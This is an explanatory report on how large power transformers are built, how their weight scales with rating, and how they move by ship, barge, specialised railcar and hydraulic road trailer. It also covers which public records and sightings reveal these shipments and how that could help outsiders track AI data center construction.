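# Moving Large Power Transformers: Heavy Haulage, Oversize-Load Permits and the Public Traces They Leave

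## What is a large power transformer, and why is it moved in one piece?

A transformer raises or lowers the voltage of alternating current. A substation is a site where transformers and switches change voltage and connect power lines to each other or to a customer. American power stations generate electricity at about 5 to 34.5 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts), long-distance lines carry it at 115 to 765 kV, and local networks distribute it at 15 to 34.5 kV, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). Each change in voltage requires a transformer.

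A large power transformer is custom-made, costs millions of dollars, takes many months to build and can weigh 400 tons. Most transformers are small. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* covers the units near homes, commercial buildings and industrial sites, and utilities often keep spares of those.

Power is voltage times current, so a line at ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the same wire loses only about a hundredth as much. When a data center developer sought service in Stafford County, Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy found that its two closest substations lacked the capacity, according to the final order of the state's utility regulator (Virginia State Corporation Commission, 2025). Dominion proposed a new substation, Centreport, to step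 power down from 230 kV to 34.5 kV. The conductor it specified can carry 1,573 megavolt-amperes at 230 kV in summer. At 34.5 kV, the same current in the same wire would deliver only about 236. A customer that needs hundreds of megawatts therefore has the high-voltage line brought close to its site and the transformers installed there.

A transformer's rating is the most power it can carry, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is a million volt-amperes, or volts multiplied by amperes. It differs slightly from a megawatt because some of the current in an alternating circuit does no useful work. That current only builds up and releases magnetic and electric fields in the equipment, but it still heats the windings. The power factor is the useful share, so at a power factor of 0.95, 100 MVA delivers 95 megawatts.

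Organizations define a "large" power transformer differently. The U.S. Department of Energy uses a minimum of 100 MVA. The U.S. International Trade Commission used 60 MVA in a 2011 antidumping case on Korean imports, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, counts transformers at power stations from 75 MVA. The difference matters because data centers use transformers between 60 and 100 MVA.

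### Core, windings and tank

A transformer changes voltage using a core, which is a closed frame of thin silicon-steel sheets, and windings, which are coils of insulated copper around it. Alternating current in one winding creates an alternating magnetic field in the core, and that field induces a voltage in the other winding in proportion to its number of turns. If the second winding has a tenth as many turns as the first, it has a tenth of the voltage. In the common core-form design, the windings enclose the legs of the core. In the shell-form design, the core surrounds the windings, which uses more steel but withstands short circuits better.

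A steel tank encloses the core and windings and holds oil, which insulates them and carries away their heat. Radiators on the outside cool the oil. Bushings, which are insulated conductors that pass through the tank wall, connect the windings to the power lines. The core accounts for much of the weight. A unit of 300 to 500 MVA needs roughly 85 to 110 tons of core steel, according to an industry estimate cited by the U.S. Department of Energy.

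After testing, the factory prepares the transformer for the journey by draining the oil and removing the radiators, bushings and surge arresters (devices that protect against lightning and switching surges). The shipping weight is the weight of the remaining steel box with the core and windings inside.

The tank stays closed during transport because of how the factory makes the core and windings. Moisture weakens the insulation, so the factory dries the assembled core and windings and must have the tank ready before drying ends, or they start to absorb water again. Final assembly needs a clean room because even a tiny amount of dust or moisture can impair performance. The manufacturer then tests the voltage ratios, power rating and impedance. A crew that separated the core from the windings for transport would have to repeat most of this work at a construction site, with heavy cranes, drying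 equipment and test gear, and the factory's test results would no longer apply to the reassembled unit. Some manufacturers supply units for assembly on site, and lighter designs exist, but manufacturers normally ship the core and windings together in their tank.

Each unit is also nearly unique. Manufacturers build about 1.3 transformers per design, a figure Pereira (2026) repeats in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a set of slides for the grid operator PJM. A few units go into storage as spares, but a large transformer on the move usually belongs to one site, because its buyer ordered it for that site's voltages and load.

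### How weight grows with rating

In 2014, the U.S. Department of Energy gave the weight of a large power transformer as roughly 100 to 400 US tons (2,000 pounds each). Its 2024 range is 150 to 400. The 2014 edition also gives NERC's estimates for typical units. A three-phase transformer handles all three of the alternating currents that make up grid power, while a single-phase transformer handles only one, so a site needs three of them. A generator step-up transformer at a power station raises the generator's voltage to that of the transmission line.

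| Type | Voltage (kV) | Rating (MVA) | Weight (tons) | Width × length × height (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, three-phase | 230–115 | 300 | 170 | 21 × 27 × 25 |
| Transmission, three-phase | 345–138 | 500 | 335 | 45 × 25 × 30 |
| Transmission, three-phase | 765–138 | 750 | 410 | 56 × 40 × 45 |
| Transmission, single-phase | 765–345 | 500 | 235 | 40 × 30 × 40 |
| Generator step-up, three-phase | 115–13.8 | 75 | 110 | 16 × 25 × 20 |
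| Generator step-up, three-phase | 345–13.8 | 300 | 185 | 21 × 40 × 27 |
| Generator step-up, single-phase | 345–22 | 300 | 225 | 35 × 20 × 30 |
| Generator step-up, single-phase | 765–26 | 500 | 325 | 33 × 25 × 40 |

The dimensions almost certainly describe the finished transformer on its foundation, with bushings and radiators in place, because a load 45 feet high would not fit under an ordinary bridge. It is unclear from the table whether the weights include oil, so they are only a rough guide to shipping weight.

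Weight grows more slowly than rating, and Sullivan, Reese and colleagues, in *On Size and Magnetics*, show why in a few lines. The voltage of a winding depends on its number of turns, the frequency $f$, the density of the magnetic field in the steel $B$ and the cross-section of the core $A_c$. The current depends on the current density in the copper $J$ and the cross-section of the winding $A_w$, divided by the number of turns. Multiply the two and the number of turns drops out:

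$$\text{rating} \propto f \, B \, J \, A_c \, A_w$$

The frequency is fixed, and the materials limit $B$ and $J$, so the rating depends on the product of two areas. Doubling every dimension multiplies each area by four and their product by sixteen, but it multiplies the volume, and therefore the weight, by only eight. Rating thus rises as the fourth power of length and weight as the third, so weight rises as rating to the power 3/4. Doubling the rating increases the weight by about 68 percent ($2^{0.75} \approx 1.68$).

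The derivation assumes that the transformer can get rid of its heat. Heat arises throughout the volume but leaves through the surface, which grows more slowly. Sullivan and colleagues calculate that if the surface sets the limit, rating rises only as length to the power of about 3.1, and weight becomes nearly proportional to rating. Large transformers avoid much of this limit because external radiators add cooling surface beyond that of the core and windings.

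Real designs fit the 3/4 rule well if they come from the same family. Bossi, Baggini and Scholand (2013), in *Design Report on Large Power Transformers*, worked out designs at 25, 63 and 100 MVA for a European efficiency regulation. In the least efficient design at each rating, the core steel and copper together weigh 18.5, 36.5 and 51.1 metric tons. The rule, applied to the 25 MVA design, predicts 36.9 and 52.2 metric tons for the two larger ones.

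The same designs also show that the rule can be badly misleading. At 100 MVA the most efficient design contains 85.8 metric tons of core steel and copper, because more metal means lower losses. That is 68 percent more than the least efficient design at the same rating, and the same increase the rule gives for going from 100 to 200 MVA. In the American table, the 500 MVA entries range from 235 to 335 tons. The table's two three-phase generator transformers are rated at 75 and 300 MVA and weigh 110 and 185 tons, but scaling up from the smaller one by the rule gives 311 tons for the larger. Someone who reads a weight off a road permit can tell that the cargo is a substantial transformer, but could easily be wrong about its rating by a factor of two.

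### How many transformers does a 1,000-megawatt campus need?

A data center campus that draws 1,000 megawatts at a power factor of 0.95 needs 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053 MVA, of transformer capacity. Six 200 MVA units provide 1,200 MVA, but if one fails, the remaining 1,000 MVA is about 53 MVA short of full load. A seventh unit lets the campus run at full load with one out of service.

Scaling down from the 300 MVA transmission unit in the table, which weighs 170 tons, gives about 125 tons for each 200 MVA unit and about 880 tons for all seven. A single transformer could carry the whole load, since Orosz (2019) puts the largest at 1,500 MVA. By the same scaling, a 1,053 MVA unit would weigh about 435 tons, against 750 for six 200 MVA units, so splitting the load takes much more steel and copper. In return, the campus keeps its power when one transformer fails, and no single piece is heavier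 than the heaviest unit in the table.

The manufacturer Virginia Transformer's *Data Centers, Substations, and More* (2026) reports a newly completed 200.4 MVA unit for a data center in Plano, Illinois, so units of about 200 MVA do exist. Other documented sites use much smaller ones. Dominion's Edsall substation in Fairfax County will start with four 84 MVA transformers that step 230 kV down to 34.5 kV, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulator Approves Electricity Transmission Line and Towers in Alexandria* reported that the substation will serve one 176-megawatt data center. The engineering firm Salas O'Brien's project page *Data Center Substation* describes a 672 MVA substation in Indiana with twelve 56 MVA transformers for two data centers. All sixteen of these smaller units fall short of the 100 MVA in the definition, and the Indiana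 ones are also below the 60 MVA line.

Edsall has smaller transformers and more spare capacity. At a power factor of 0.95, its customer needs about 185 MVA, and Dominion plans to install 336. Any three of the four transformers could carry more than the full load. A 1,000-megawatt campus built the same way would need about 1,900 MVA of transformers, or ten units of 200 MVA or 23 of Edsall's size. Seven is therefore near the low end, and it depends on large units. Such units may be becoming more common. Prolec GE's *Economics of Transformer Design* (2024) reports growing MVA ratings in the data center market, though a manufacturer's sales slides are weak evidence.

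Anyone counting heavy loads will find more of these smaller units, but each is less conspicuous. It is hard to say how much less, because an 84 MVA transformer would weigh about 65 tons if scaled down from the 300 MVA transmission unit, but about 120 tons if scaled up from the 75 MVA generator unit. At either weight, it is far too heavy for an ordinary truck.

### Why anyone would watch

A large AI data center needs a large electrical connection, and the equipment for it is hard to move unseen because a 125-ton steel transformer tank, unlike a shipment of processors, cannot travel in an ordinary truck. Outside observers already follow such sites by other means. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate the power capacity of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and tracks its substation and buildings. Epoch AI recorded that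 by September 2026 the customer had received six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for the computers alone. A transformer has to reach a site before the substation there can work, so its journey could give earlier notice than a finished building does. That would interest neighbors, journalists and competitors, and perhaps one day inspectors checking compliance with an agreement on AI.

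## How does a transformer travel by rail and water?

An imported transformer usually changes vehicles at least three times. A trailer, barge or railcar takes it from the factory to a port, and a ship carries it to the United States. A barge or railcar then brings it as close to the site as water or track allows, and a heavy trailer takes it the rest of the way. A unit made in North America doesn't need the ship. Transport by rail or water requires no state road permits until the cargo reaches a public road, which is a large advantage on a route through several states.

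### From the factory to the last dock or siding

Before the transformer leaves the factory, workers fill the drained tank with dry air or nitrogen to keep moisture out. They also attach impact recorders so the buyer can tell whether rough handling may have shifted the core. At the American port, the transformer moves from the ship to a barge or railcar.

BNSF Logistics, a freight company, describes moving an 844,000-pound (422-ton) transformer from the Port of New Orleans to a power station. The company placed a barge at the port, and its engineers calculated how to lash the load to the deck. The barge carried the transformer to a landing near the station, where it was rolled off on wheels. The last few miles were difficult because the station stood near a county line, at the end of narrow county roads not built for such loads. Engineers surveyed the roads and checked the bridges before officials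 approved the route. The company's account does not name the customer or the power station.

Large transformers can travel by water as well as by rail, as the New Orleans move shows, so The Autopian's *Some Of The Wildest Trains Carry Million-Pound Equipment* (2025) overstates the case when it says rail is really the only way to deliver one. Barges have much more room for tall and wide cargo than rail cars do. According to The Autopian, loads on the Schnabel cars that BNSF Railway moves for its clients can be at most 13 feet 1 inch wide and 19 feet 9 inches high. However, most sites are far from water. Where a river does run close, a dock such as the one at Manchester, Ohio, can serve as the transfer point to the road.

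Shipping a transformer by rail requires choosing a siding, a side track where a crew can unload it. Hamilton (2024), a clearance manager at the railroad CSX, warned shippers in *Clearance Panel* that the closest track may suit neither them nor the railroad, and that private and railroad-owned tracks have different rules. The manufacturer Hitachi Energy (2023) told the Railway Industrial Clearance Association, the trade group for oversized rail freight, that siding owners sometimes negotiate at length before signing an agreement, which delays delivery.

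North American factories usually load large units straight onto railcars. Hitachi Energy's plant in Varennes, Quebec, builds transformers that weigh up to 850,000 pounds (425 tons) in transport. Progressive Railroading reports that CSX carries transformers from Hyundai's plant in Montgomery, Alabama, on routes its clearance staff chose for their lack of obstructions, and that the plant's expansion includes a new rail spur. Virginia Transformer plans a rail-served plant in Colbert County, Alabama, for units of up to 500 MVA, according to Norfolk Southern's *Rail is essential to America's energy buildout*. Power transmission equipment makes up most of the heavy and oversized cargo on North American railroads, according to HLPFI's *Heavy-duty railfreight*.

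### Depressed-deck and Schnabel cars

A standard flatcar carries up to about 202,000 pounds, or 101 tons. The 200 MVA data center unit, estimated earlier at 125 tons, is too heavy for one. It needs a depressed-deck car, whose floor is lower between the front and rear wheels so that the cargo fits under bridges.

The car spreads the weight through layers of beams. On an eight-axle car, each end of the deck rests on the middle of a beam called a span bolster. Each bolster rests on two trucks (the frames that hold the wheels), and each truck has two axles. If a 250,000-pound transformer is exactly centered, each end of the deck takes 125,000 pounds, each truck 62,500 and each axle 31,250, plus a share of the car's own weight. Adding another layer of beams doubles the number of axles to 16. Other arrangements give 12 or 20.

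A Schnabel car consists of two separate halves, each with a long lifting arm. The crew bolts the cargo between the arms and raises it off the ground. Because the car has no deck, a tall transformer can hang just above the rails. The transformer's tank forms the middle of the railcar, so it has to be strong enough to hold the two halves together under load. If a cargo is too weak, the crew can set it on a bridge between the arms. When the car is empty, the two arms connect to each other.

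The largest Schnabel car has 36 axles and can carry 2 million pounds (1,000 tons), according to its operator, Kasgro Rail (2025). The car itself weighs about 400 tons, so fully loaded it puts about 39 tons on each axle. That is only slightly more than an ordinary heavy freight car in North America, which has a gross weight of 286,000 pounds and puts almost 36 tons on each of its four axles.

Length causes a different problem. A railcar is straight and the track is not, so on a curve the middle of the car cuts across the inside. If the supports are a distance $L$ apart and the curve has radius $R$, the middle moves inward by about

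$$d = \frac{L^2}{8R}$$

On a curve with a radius of 1,000 feet, the middle of a car with supports 60 feet apart shifts about 5 inches toward the inside of the curve. With supports 150 feet apart, it shifts about 34 inches, enough to hit a signal or a passing train. Some Schnabel cars have hydraulic rams that move the load to compensate. The 36-axle car can shift its load 40 inches sideways and 44 inches vertically, so the crew can push the cargo toward the outside of a curve or lift it over an obstacle. The Autopian reports that on double track the load may still hang over the whole neighboring track, and dispatchers then have to keep other trains away.

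Railroads put empty cars, called spacers or idlers, on either side of the car carrying the transformer, so that a bridge span does not have to hold both the transformer and a locomotive, which weighs roughly 200 tons. Hitachi Energy said in 2023 that 60 to 70 percent of its large units now needed spacers because of old infrastructure. Its factories have room to keep at most four to six spacers with the loaded cars.

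A Schnabel car travels in a train of its own, with a locomotive, tool cars and often a caboose for the crew, which may include mechanics and welders. It moves at 10 to 25 miles per hour, and delivery can take a week or longer. Some depressed-deck loads also need special trains. Hitachi Energy (2024) reported that most of its converter transformers, which connect ordinary lines to high-voltage direct-current ones, needed them. Railroads schedule these trains differently and refuse to run them at certain times, such as the holiday season. In 2015 Union Pacific charged $120 per mile for a special train on top of normal freight charges, with a minimum of $24,000.

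### How many of these cars exist?

The U.S. Department of Energy's 2024 report lists about three specialized railcars available for large transformers, while older accounts give about 30 Schnabel cars in North America. Both figures can be right because there are several ways to count the cars.

| Number | Date | Cars counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 2012 | Schnabel cars of every size in North America |
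| 10 | Before about 2017 | Schnabel cars with 20 or more axles in North America |
| About 3 | 2024 | "Specialized" cars available, as the Department of Energy counts them |
| 1 | 2025 | Schnabel cars in Kasgro's fleet |
| 14 | 2025 | Kasgro's depressed-deck cars with 16 or 20 axles |
| 98 | 2025 | Kasgro's depressed-deck cars with 8 or 12 axles |

The count of ten comes from a Kasgro list that the forum user pro hobby copied into *Schnabel cars in service in the USA (North America)*. The list is undated, but it includes, as active, a car due for retirement in 2017. Eight of the ten were due to retire by 2023, at 40 or 50 years old. One can stay in service until 2053, and the status of the other was unknown. If the owners kept to those dates, only one or two of the big cars remain. But a retirement date does not prove that an owner scrapped a car, and some owners may have obtained extensions.

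Ownership reduces the supply further. A contributor to the same forum who knew about Siemens's shipments said Siemens used two of the ten cars mainly to deliver gas turbines from its plant in Charlotte, North Carolina. Another belonged to Hydro One, an Ontario utility. A transformer maker could not count on hiring either company's cars.

The figure of three therefore most likely refers to very large Schnabel cars that a shipper can hire. It cannot include all heavy-duty railcars, because Kasgro alone has 14 depressed-deck cars with at least 16 axles. TTX, which the major railroads jointly own, also has depressed-deck and flat cars with 4, 8 or 12 axles that carry between 213,000 and 744,350 pounds (Karcz, 2024, *TTX Overview and Equipment Update*).

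The fleet is also growing, mostly with smaller cars. In May 2025 Kasgro listed four 8-axle and two 16-axle depressed-deck cars as new or in progress. It had plans for a 24-axle Schnabel car and a 24-axle depressed-deck car but had built neither.

The shortage of Schnabel cars hardly matters for a data center, because a 125-ton transformer fits on an eight-axle depressed-deck car, and Kasgro has 72 of those. The shortage affects the heaviest transmission and power station units, such as Hitachi Energy's 425-ton ones, which are too heavy for any TTX car. It also affects converter transformers, which almost always need 16 axles or more. Shippers of smaller units still have to wait, because a depressed-deck car may be in Houston or California when a factory in Quebec needs it. Hitachi Energy books cars at least a couple of months ahead, and some arrive late, dirty or unfit to load.

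### How a railroad clears a load

Rail clearance is a railroad's approval for an oversized or overweight shipment on a particular route. CSX requires a clearance request for any open-top load more than 11 feet high, 10 feet 8 inches wide or 60 feet long, or heavier than 150,000 pounds. It also requires one for a load that is worth more than $1 million, overhangs the car, or weighs over 140,000 pounds and is under 18 feet long. An 84 MVA transformer like those planned for the Edsall substation might weigh as little as 130,000 pounds, but it would probably still need a request because of its height or price.

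Planning for rail transport starts before the transformer is built. Hitachi Energy begins designing a unit at least two years before shipment and uses a preliminary clearance from the railroad to decide how large the tank can be. To get this clearance, the shipper sends the railroad the expected dimensions and weight, an end-view drawing of the load, and the destination. If the route crosses several railroads, each has to approve its own part.

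The railroad's clearance staff then compare the outline of the load with the space available along the route, including at bridges, tunnels, signals and neighboring tracks, and allow for sideways movement on curves. Bridge engineers check whether each span can hold the loaded car, given its weight and axle spacing. The railroad may approve the trip, require a detour, or approve it with conditions such as a low speed, spacer cars or a ban on passing other trains.

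Final approval depends on measurements of the loaded car. *ONE-CSX Dimensional Load Process* (Dougherty, 2023) describes the procedure at CSX. The shipper first obtains a clearance file number and a price, orders the car, and loads it with advice from the railroad's engineers. An inspector then measures every extreme point of the cargo on the car, ideally on straight, level track, and sends a report to the clearance bureau. Small errors matter. Inspectors once found a load 2 inches off center, and another time a measurement 4 inches different from the specification because the manufacturer had revised its product without sending the new drawing. If the car leans slightly, the error grows with height.

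The Department of Energy estimates that clearance can take up to nine months. According to Hitachi Energy, a clearance is now valid for only six months, down from a year before about 2018. If design begins two years before shipment, the first clearance will expire about 18 months before the transformer ships. If the railroad changes something on the route in that time, a transformer already in production may no longer fit.

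The shipper has to name a destination while the transformer is still a design, so a railroad may learn of a new substation about two years before the equipment arrives. CSX asks where the transformer will be unloaded from the train and for the address of the pad, the foundation where it will stand.

### Who can see the journey?

Each leg leaves different records, and the public can see much more of the sea leg than of the rail leg.

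| Leg | Trace | Who holds it | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | Ship's position and port calls | Ship-tracking services, ports | Yes |
| Sea | Customs manifest | U.S. Customs and Border Protection | Partly |
| River | Position of the towboat | Ship-tracking services | Usually, but not the cargo |
| Rail | Clearance file and siding agreement | Railroads, shipper, siding owner | No |
| Rail | Car movements, trackside weights and images | Railroads; the shipper sees some | No |
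| Rail | Photographs and sightings | Rail enthusiasts | Yes, if someone posts them |

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System, which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signals, and websites publish them, so it is easy to follow a heavy-lift ship from South Korea to New Orleans, although the signals do not list its cargo. On the river, most commercial towboats broadcast too, but a barge without an engine normally does not, so an observer has to know which towboat is pushing the barge to follow it.

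The customs manifest supplies some of the missing information. Under section 431 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the public can see a general description of a ship's cargo, the number of packages, the gross weight, the name of the ship, the ports of loading and discharge, and the country of origin. The names and addresses of the importer and the foreign shipper are also public unless the importer requests confidentiality, which lasts two years and is renewable. The government can also withhold information if releasing it would be likely to cause injury or property damage. Trade-data companies buy the records and sell access to them.

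A confidentiality request therefore removes the names from the public manifest but not the weight. Few goods weigh more than 100 metric tons in a single package, so a transformer is easy to identify if the description is accurate and specific. Its destination is harder to find, because the listed importer may be the manufacturer's American subsidiary or a freight forwarder, with an office address, and a transformer unloaded at New Orleans could go almost anywhere in the Mississippi basin. The rule also covers only ships, so a transformer that arrives by train from Varennes has no public customs manifest.

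Railroads collect detailed information about the loads they carry. Dougherty describes over 1,000 trackside detectors on the CSX network. Some measure the force of each wheel, from which the railroad can calculate a car's total weight, and inspection portals photograph whole trains with 23 cameras. CSX also assigns staff to track oversized loads. With these records and the clearance files, an outsider could learn what was moving, how heavy it was and where it was going. But railroads are private companies, so public-records laws do not cover their files. Federal law also forbids them to disclose a shipment's contents, destination or route without consent if disclosure could harm the customer or reveal the customer's business to a competitor.

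People who watch trains for fun can also record these moves precisely. An album by Bungard, in *(CEBX)*, includes a photograph of a 36-axle Schnabel car at Paris, Ontario, on August 22, 2010. The caption gives the train's identification number, the weight of the cargo (1.2 million pounds) and the next stop, London, Ontario, that night. The photographer posted it two days later. In January 2015, McDowell (2015) photographed a Schnabel car in Columbia, South Carolina, and wrote that it was going to Savannah to collect loads for Plant Vogtle, a nuclear power station in Georgia. The car was still empty, so the caption identified the destination before the cargo was loaded. A reader of The Autopian described a transformer that crossed Michigan by Schnabel car in the spring of 2025, and linked to a forum where enthusiasts log the locations of CSX trains.

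These sightings are a poor sample of transformer traffic. Enthusiasts look out for Schnabel cars because they are rare; The Autopian compares seeing one to finding the holy grail. The known destinations in these examples are also power stations, which were already public knowledge. A 125-ton transformer for a data center would more likely travel on an eight-axle car, perhaps in an ordinary freight train, and far fewer people would photograph it or ask where it was going.

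## How is it carried over public roads?

The transformer travels by road from the siding or dock to the substation. On US Interstate highways, a truck and its cargo can weigh at most 80,000 pounds without a special permit. A 125-ton data center transformer weighs 250,000 pounds without the trailer, so a specialist hauler moves it slowly on a vehicle with dozens of axles.

### Platform trailers, girder trailers and self-propelled transporters

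A hydraulic platform trailer is a low steel deck on many rows of small wheels, pulled by a heavy truck. Haulers build it from modules that connect end to end or side by side. Each row of wheels is called an axle line. The usual axle line, which *Equipment Information* describes for trailers of the hauler Mammoet, has two short axles side by side with four tires on each. The axles swivel so that a long trailer can get around a tight corner. But the transformer sits on a deck about four feet above the road, which makes the loaded vehicle tall.

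For long highway trips, haulers can use a dual-lane trailer, whose wheels are much farther apart than usual. The German manufacturer Goldhofer's catalog, *Heavy-Duty Modules (Towed & Self-Propelled)*, lists one that can widen from 14 to 20 feet while moving. Its axle lines are 9 feet 1 inch apart, compared with 4 feet 11 inches on the company's standard platform trailers. *New Goldhofer system* (Koster, 2008) reports that the wider design qualifies for higher axle loads on American public roads.

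A girder trailer is the road equivalent of a Schnabel car, with the transformer hanging close to the ground between two sets of wheels. *Moving 335-Ton Electrical Transformers on Public Roads Is a Big Job* (Gilboy, 2024) describes a 28-axle girder trailer that carried seven 670,000-pound transformers, one at a time, about 80 miles across Wyoming. The trailer splits lengthwise so the crew can slide the transformer between the halves, rejoin them and lift the load into place.

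A self-propelled modular transporter is a platform that moves under its own engine, without a truck. One operator walks beside it with a controller. Each pair of wheels can turn all the way around, so the transporter can move sideways or rotate on the spot. The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Use of Self-Propelled Modular Transporters to Remove and Replace Bridges* gives its usual loaded speed as 3 miles per hour and its capacity as 26 to 33 tons per axle line. That suits it to the last stretch of a move, inside a substation. In Barnhart's *Transformer on the Move*, a 255,000-pound transformer travels 146 miles to a Minnesota nuclear plant on a dual-lane trailer, then enters the substation on a transporter with six axle lines.

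### How hydraulics share the weight

On a trailer with rigid suspension, a bump would lift part of the deck and leave a few axles carrying most of the weight. A hydraulic trailer instead has a ram, a piston in a cylinder of oil, above each axle. Hoses connect the rams in groups. Oil flows freely within a group, so the pressure $p$ is the same in every ram, and each piston of area $A$ pushes up with the same force:

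$$F = pA$$

When a wheel rides over a bump, its ram shortens and pushes oil into the others, which lengthen slightly, so every axle in the group still carries the same load. On Mammoet's trailers, the rams can absorb about 13 inches of movement up or down.

A single group for the whole trailer would be unstable, because oil would flow out of the rams on the lower side and the load would tip further. Haulers normally divide the rams into three groups, which support the deck like the legs of a stool. The vehicle stays upright as long as the load's center of gravity is inside the triangle they form. Haulers may use four groups for a tall load, but the frame can then twist and the weight can shift between axles.

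### What the road and the bridges carry

A self-propelled transporter with two side-by-side platforms carried a transformer through the village of Sunbury, Ohio, in 2013. The transformer accounted for 472,000 of the loaded vehicle's 825,000 pounds, according to Berg (2013) in *Count the Wheels Under This Heavy-Haul Trailer!*.

| Part | Number | Weight on each (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Axle line | 21 | 39,286 |
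| Short axle | 84 | 9,821 |
| Wheel | 336 | 2,455 |

Each of the transporter's tires put much less weight on the pavement than a wheel on the rear axles of a fully loaded ordinary truck, which carries up to 4,250 pounds. Berg (2013) reports in *WD-40 Among Tools Used by Edwards Crew to Move Massive Transformer* that a later transformer for the same substation weighed 525,800 pounds. It traveled on the same number of wheels, so each wheel carried roughly 2,600 pounds if the transporter itself weighed about the same as before. The foreman thought that was too little for good traction. On the first trip, some wheels had slipped on a hill, and two forklifts had to pull the vehicle up.

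A bridge has to support all the wheels on its span at once, so the distance between axles matters as well as the total weight. The Federal Highway Administration's *Federal Bridge Formula* compares two 72,000-pound trucks. On a short span, a dump truck with 18 feet between its first and last axles causes 53 percent more stress than a tractor-trailer with 64 feet between them.

Federal law therefore limits the weight on any group of consecutive axles. The Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Formula Weights* (2019) gives the rule:

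$$W = 500\left(\frac{LN}{N-1} + 12N + 36\right)$$

Here $W$ is the maximum weight in pounds, $L$ is the distance in feet between the outermost axles of the group, and $N$ is the number of axles. Four axles that span 35 feet may carry 65,500 pounds. A truck with 68,000 pounds on those four axles breaks the law even if its total weight is legal. An exception in the law would permit that load if the outermost axles were one foot farther apart.

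The rule counts side-by-side axles as one, so the Sunbury transporter counted as having 21. At Goldhofer's standard spacing, they would span about 98 feet, and the formula's weight limit would be 195,500 pounds. The loaded transporter weighed more than four times that. Such a load needs a special permit and a separate check of the bridges on its route.

More than half of American bridges have spans shorter than 60 feet. With standard spacing between its axle lines, the Sunbury transporter would put about 480,000 pounds on a 60-foot span. Spacing the same lines 9 feet 1 inch apart, as on the dual-lane trailer, with the same weight on each, would reduce the load on the span to about 260,000 pounds but make the vehicle almost twice as long.

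A wider vehicle spreads the load over more of a bridge's beams, although the total weight on the span stays the same. Crane Briefing's *Edwards hauls transformer from Belgium to backroads of Ohio* (2023) describes a 562,179-pound transformer that came off a barge on a 15-line platform. To meet the state's limits for a road trip of about a mile and a quarter, the crew added 15 more lines alongside, which halved the cargo weight on each line.

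### From the published weight to the transformer's weight

Public notices usually give the gross vehicle weight, which includes the trailer and any trucks and is much higher than the transformer's shipping weight. In 2025, the utility AES received several transformers in Greene County, Ohio, through a rail site in Fairborn. One weighed 235,500 pounds, and the loaded vehicle weighed 416,276 pounds, according to the television station WHIO (2025), so the transformer made up 57 percent of the total. Its weight, about 118 tons, was close to the 125 tons estimated earlier for a 200 MVA data center unit.

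WHIO's *416,276-pound ‘superload’ to move through Miami Valley; moving road closures expected*, an earlier notice of a move with the same gross weight, did not give the transformer's own weight. A "superload" is a load so large that the state reviews it individually. Other moves for which both weights are available allow a rough conversion between the two. These moves carried a larger Greene County unit (Dayton Daily News, *Multiple Greene County roads affected by ‘superload’ being moved today*), a transformer for a Honda plant (Dayton Daily News, *Superload travels through Xenia to new Honda plant*, 2024), and one that the hauler Omega Morgan took to a substation in Klickitat County, Washington.

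| Move | Transformer (pounds) | Gross vehicle weight (pounds) | Transformer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene County, larger unit | 369,400 | 595,000 | 62% |
| Honda plant, Ohio | 356,100 | 572,000 | 62% |
| Sunbury, Ohio | 472,000 | 825,000 | 57% |
| Greene County, smaller unit | 235,500 | 416,276 | 57% |
| Klickitat County, Washington | 460,000 | Almost 950,000 | 48% |
| Wyoming | 670,000 | Over 1,500,000 | Under 45% |

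The transformer makes up a smaller share of the published weight in the western moves, partly because they needed more trucks. In Washington, one truck pulled and two pushed, with concrete blocks for traction. The Wyoming total includes helper trucks for steep grades. Six moves are a small sample, but a reasonable first estimate of the transformer's weight is 57 to 62 percent of the published weight in Ohio and 45 to 62 percent where the terrain is unknown.

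Reporters and officials often confuse the transformer's weight with the weight of the whole load. J News Network's *Super load* (2026) has "523,000-pound transformer" in its headline, but the Ohio Department of Transportation gave that figure for the whole load. The transformer's share of the total weight in Ohio loads suggests that it weighed about 300,000 to 325,000 pounds. In Greene County, a spokesperson added the transformer's 369,400 pounds to the load's 595,000 pounds, which already included the transformer, and WHIO (2025) published the total of 964,400 pounds.

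Mistaking the vehicle's gross weight for the transformer's weight also inflates the estimated rating. Under the 3/4 rule, rating rises as weight to the power 4/3. Using the Greene County vehicle's gross weight of 416,276 pounds would therefore give more than double the rating estimated from the transformer's actual weight.

### The day of the move

If the transformer arrives by rail, the crew first moves it from the railcar to the trailer, usually without a crane. At the siding for the Sunbury moves, workers jacked the railcar off its springs so it would not bounce up as the load left. They raised the transformer and placed steel rails under it. Hydraulic rams then pushed it on Teflon-faced shoes onto the transporter, a couple of feet at a time, while the crew sprayed the rails with lubricant.

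The Greene County vehicle with the smaller transformer was 117 feet long and 19 feet high. The county engineer expected the roughly eight-mile trip to the substation to take three to four hours. Interstate 675 and U.S. 35 would have been faster, but the larger loads, almost 20 feet high, could not fit under highway bridges with 15 to 16 feet of clearance. A longer trailer can avoid this problem. In 2024 a transformer crossed Warren County, Ohio, on a vehicle 306 feet long but only 16 feet 2 inches high, as WYSO reported in *ODOT* (2024).

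Local police, sheriff's deputies and the state highway patrol blocked the streets in Fairborn during a March 2025 move, according to WHIO (2025). In a rolling closure like this one, officers close the road just ahead of the load and reopen it once the load has passed. On the December trip, the load had to park from 2:00 to 4:15 p.m. if it had not passed two schools before classes ended.

An escort car often drives in front with a pole set to the height of the load. If the pole touches a wire, workers in bucket trucks raise the wire. During a June move in Greene County, crews also loosened a street light and turned it out of the way, as WHIO (2025) reported.

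Vehicles cross weak bridges at walking pace, because a slow load bounces less and puts less extra force on the structure. If a bridge is too weak even for that, the crew can lay a temporary one over it. WHIO (2025) described such a crossing during a Duke Energy move from Warren County to Butler County. The temporary bridge came in about four truckloads, and the crew needed more than five hours before the transformer could move. Roads due to reopen at 1 p.m. were still closed at 3 p.m.

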